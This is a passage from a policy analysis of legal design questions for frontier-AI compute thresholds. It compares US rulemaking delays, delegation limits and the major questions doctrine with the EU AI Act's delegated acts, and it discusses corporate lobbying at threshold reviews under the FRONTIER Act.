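US regulations usually take longer. An agency must publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and then normally wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary took a year to finish a rule and then gave 180 days' notice, the largest training runs could be eight to eleven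 times bigger by the time the rule took effect.

Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with the 30-day wait for its chip rule in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline. But public comments sometimes reveal mistakes, and an agency that rushes a rule may have to defend both the rule and its haste in court.

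#### Limits on delegation

EU lawmakers can let the Commission change only the "non-essential" elements of a law by delegated act. The compute threshold seems to qualify, since Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change it this way. Replacing the duty to notify the Commission with a duty to get its permission almost certainly would not qualify, so the EU would need new legislation to require a licence.

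In the United States, the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision makes it risky for an agency to rely on an implied power. If Congress copied the capability test from the early version of SB 1047, an agency would have to work out each year how much compute it took to match the 2024 models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that developers could challenge the agency's figures unless Congress had expressly authorised it to set them.

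The FRONTIER Act's express power to raise thresholds should be fairly safe from this challenge. But the Under Secretary can use it only to raise them, and could not switch to a capability test if compute stopped being a useful measure, however good the evidence.

A broader power could instead be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is usually easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in 2019, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. The Court kept the older test in June 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

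The major questions doctrine may be the bigger obstacle. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency has needed clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Requiring the largest AI companies to hold licences would presumably be such a decision. If Congress merely told an agency to define "frontier model" and keep the definition current, that might not be clear enough authorisation for a licensing system.

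Congress could reduce both risks by creating the licence itself and expressly authorising the agency to replace the threshold's measure as well as its number. Congress could also state the aim, such as covering models that present catastrophic risk, and list the evidence the agency must consider. The FRONTIER Act's instructions for setting thresholds already contain most of this wording, so the main change would be to remove the rule that thresholds can only be increased.

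In the European Union, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Congress cannot easily copy this system, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that a single chamber may not overturn an executive decision. Congress is left with slower tools, such as the joint resolution in S. 2938.

#### Lobbying at each review

Every review gives companies a chance to argue for a rule that suits them. A developer whose best model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would gain a lot if the threshold rose to 1.5 × 10²⁶, while the public would hardly notice. France and Germany have already pressed for a higher EU threshold to help their own companies. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers might disclose information strategically or schedule training around a review.

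An automatic formula would leave less to argue about each year, but companies would lobby harder over the formula, and a bad one would be difficult to correct. Publishing the reasons for each decision is a more modest safeguard. The FRONTIER Act requires this at each review, held every two years, even if the Under Secretary leaves the thresholds unchanged.

Whether a regulator can lower a threshold or only raise it also affects lobbying. Under the AI Act, a company that asks the Commission to reopen the threshold risks getting a lower one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a review can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, so developers have every reason to ask for an increase each time. People who want wider coverage can only argue against an increase, and would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law to lower the threshold.
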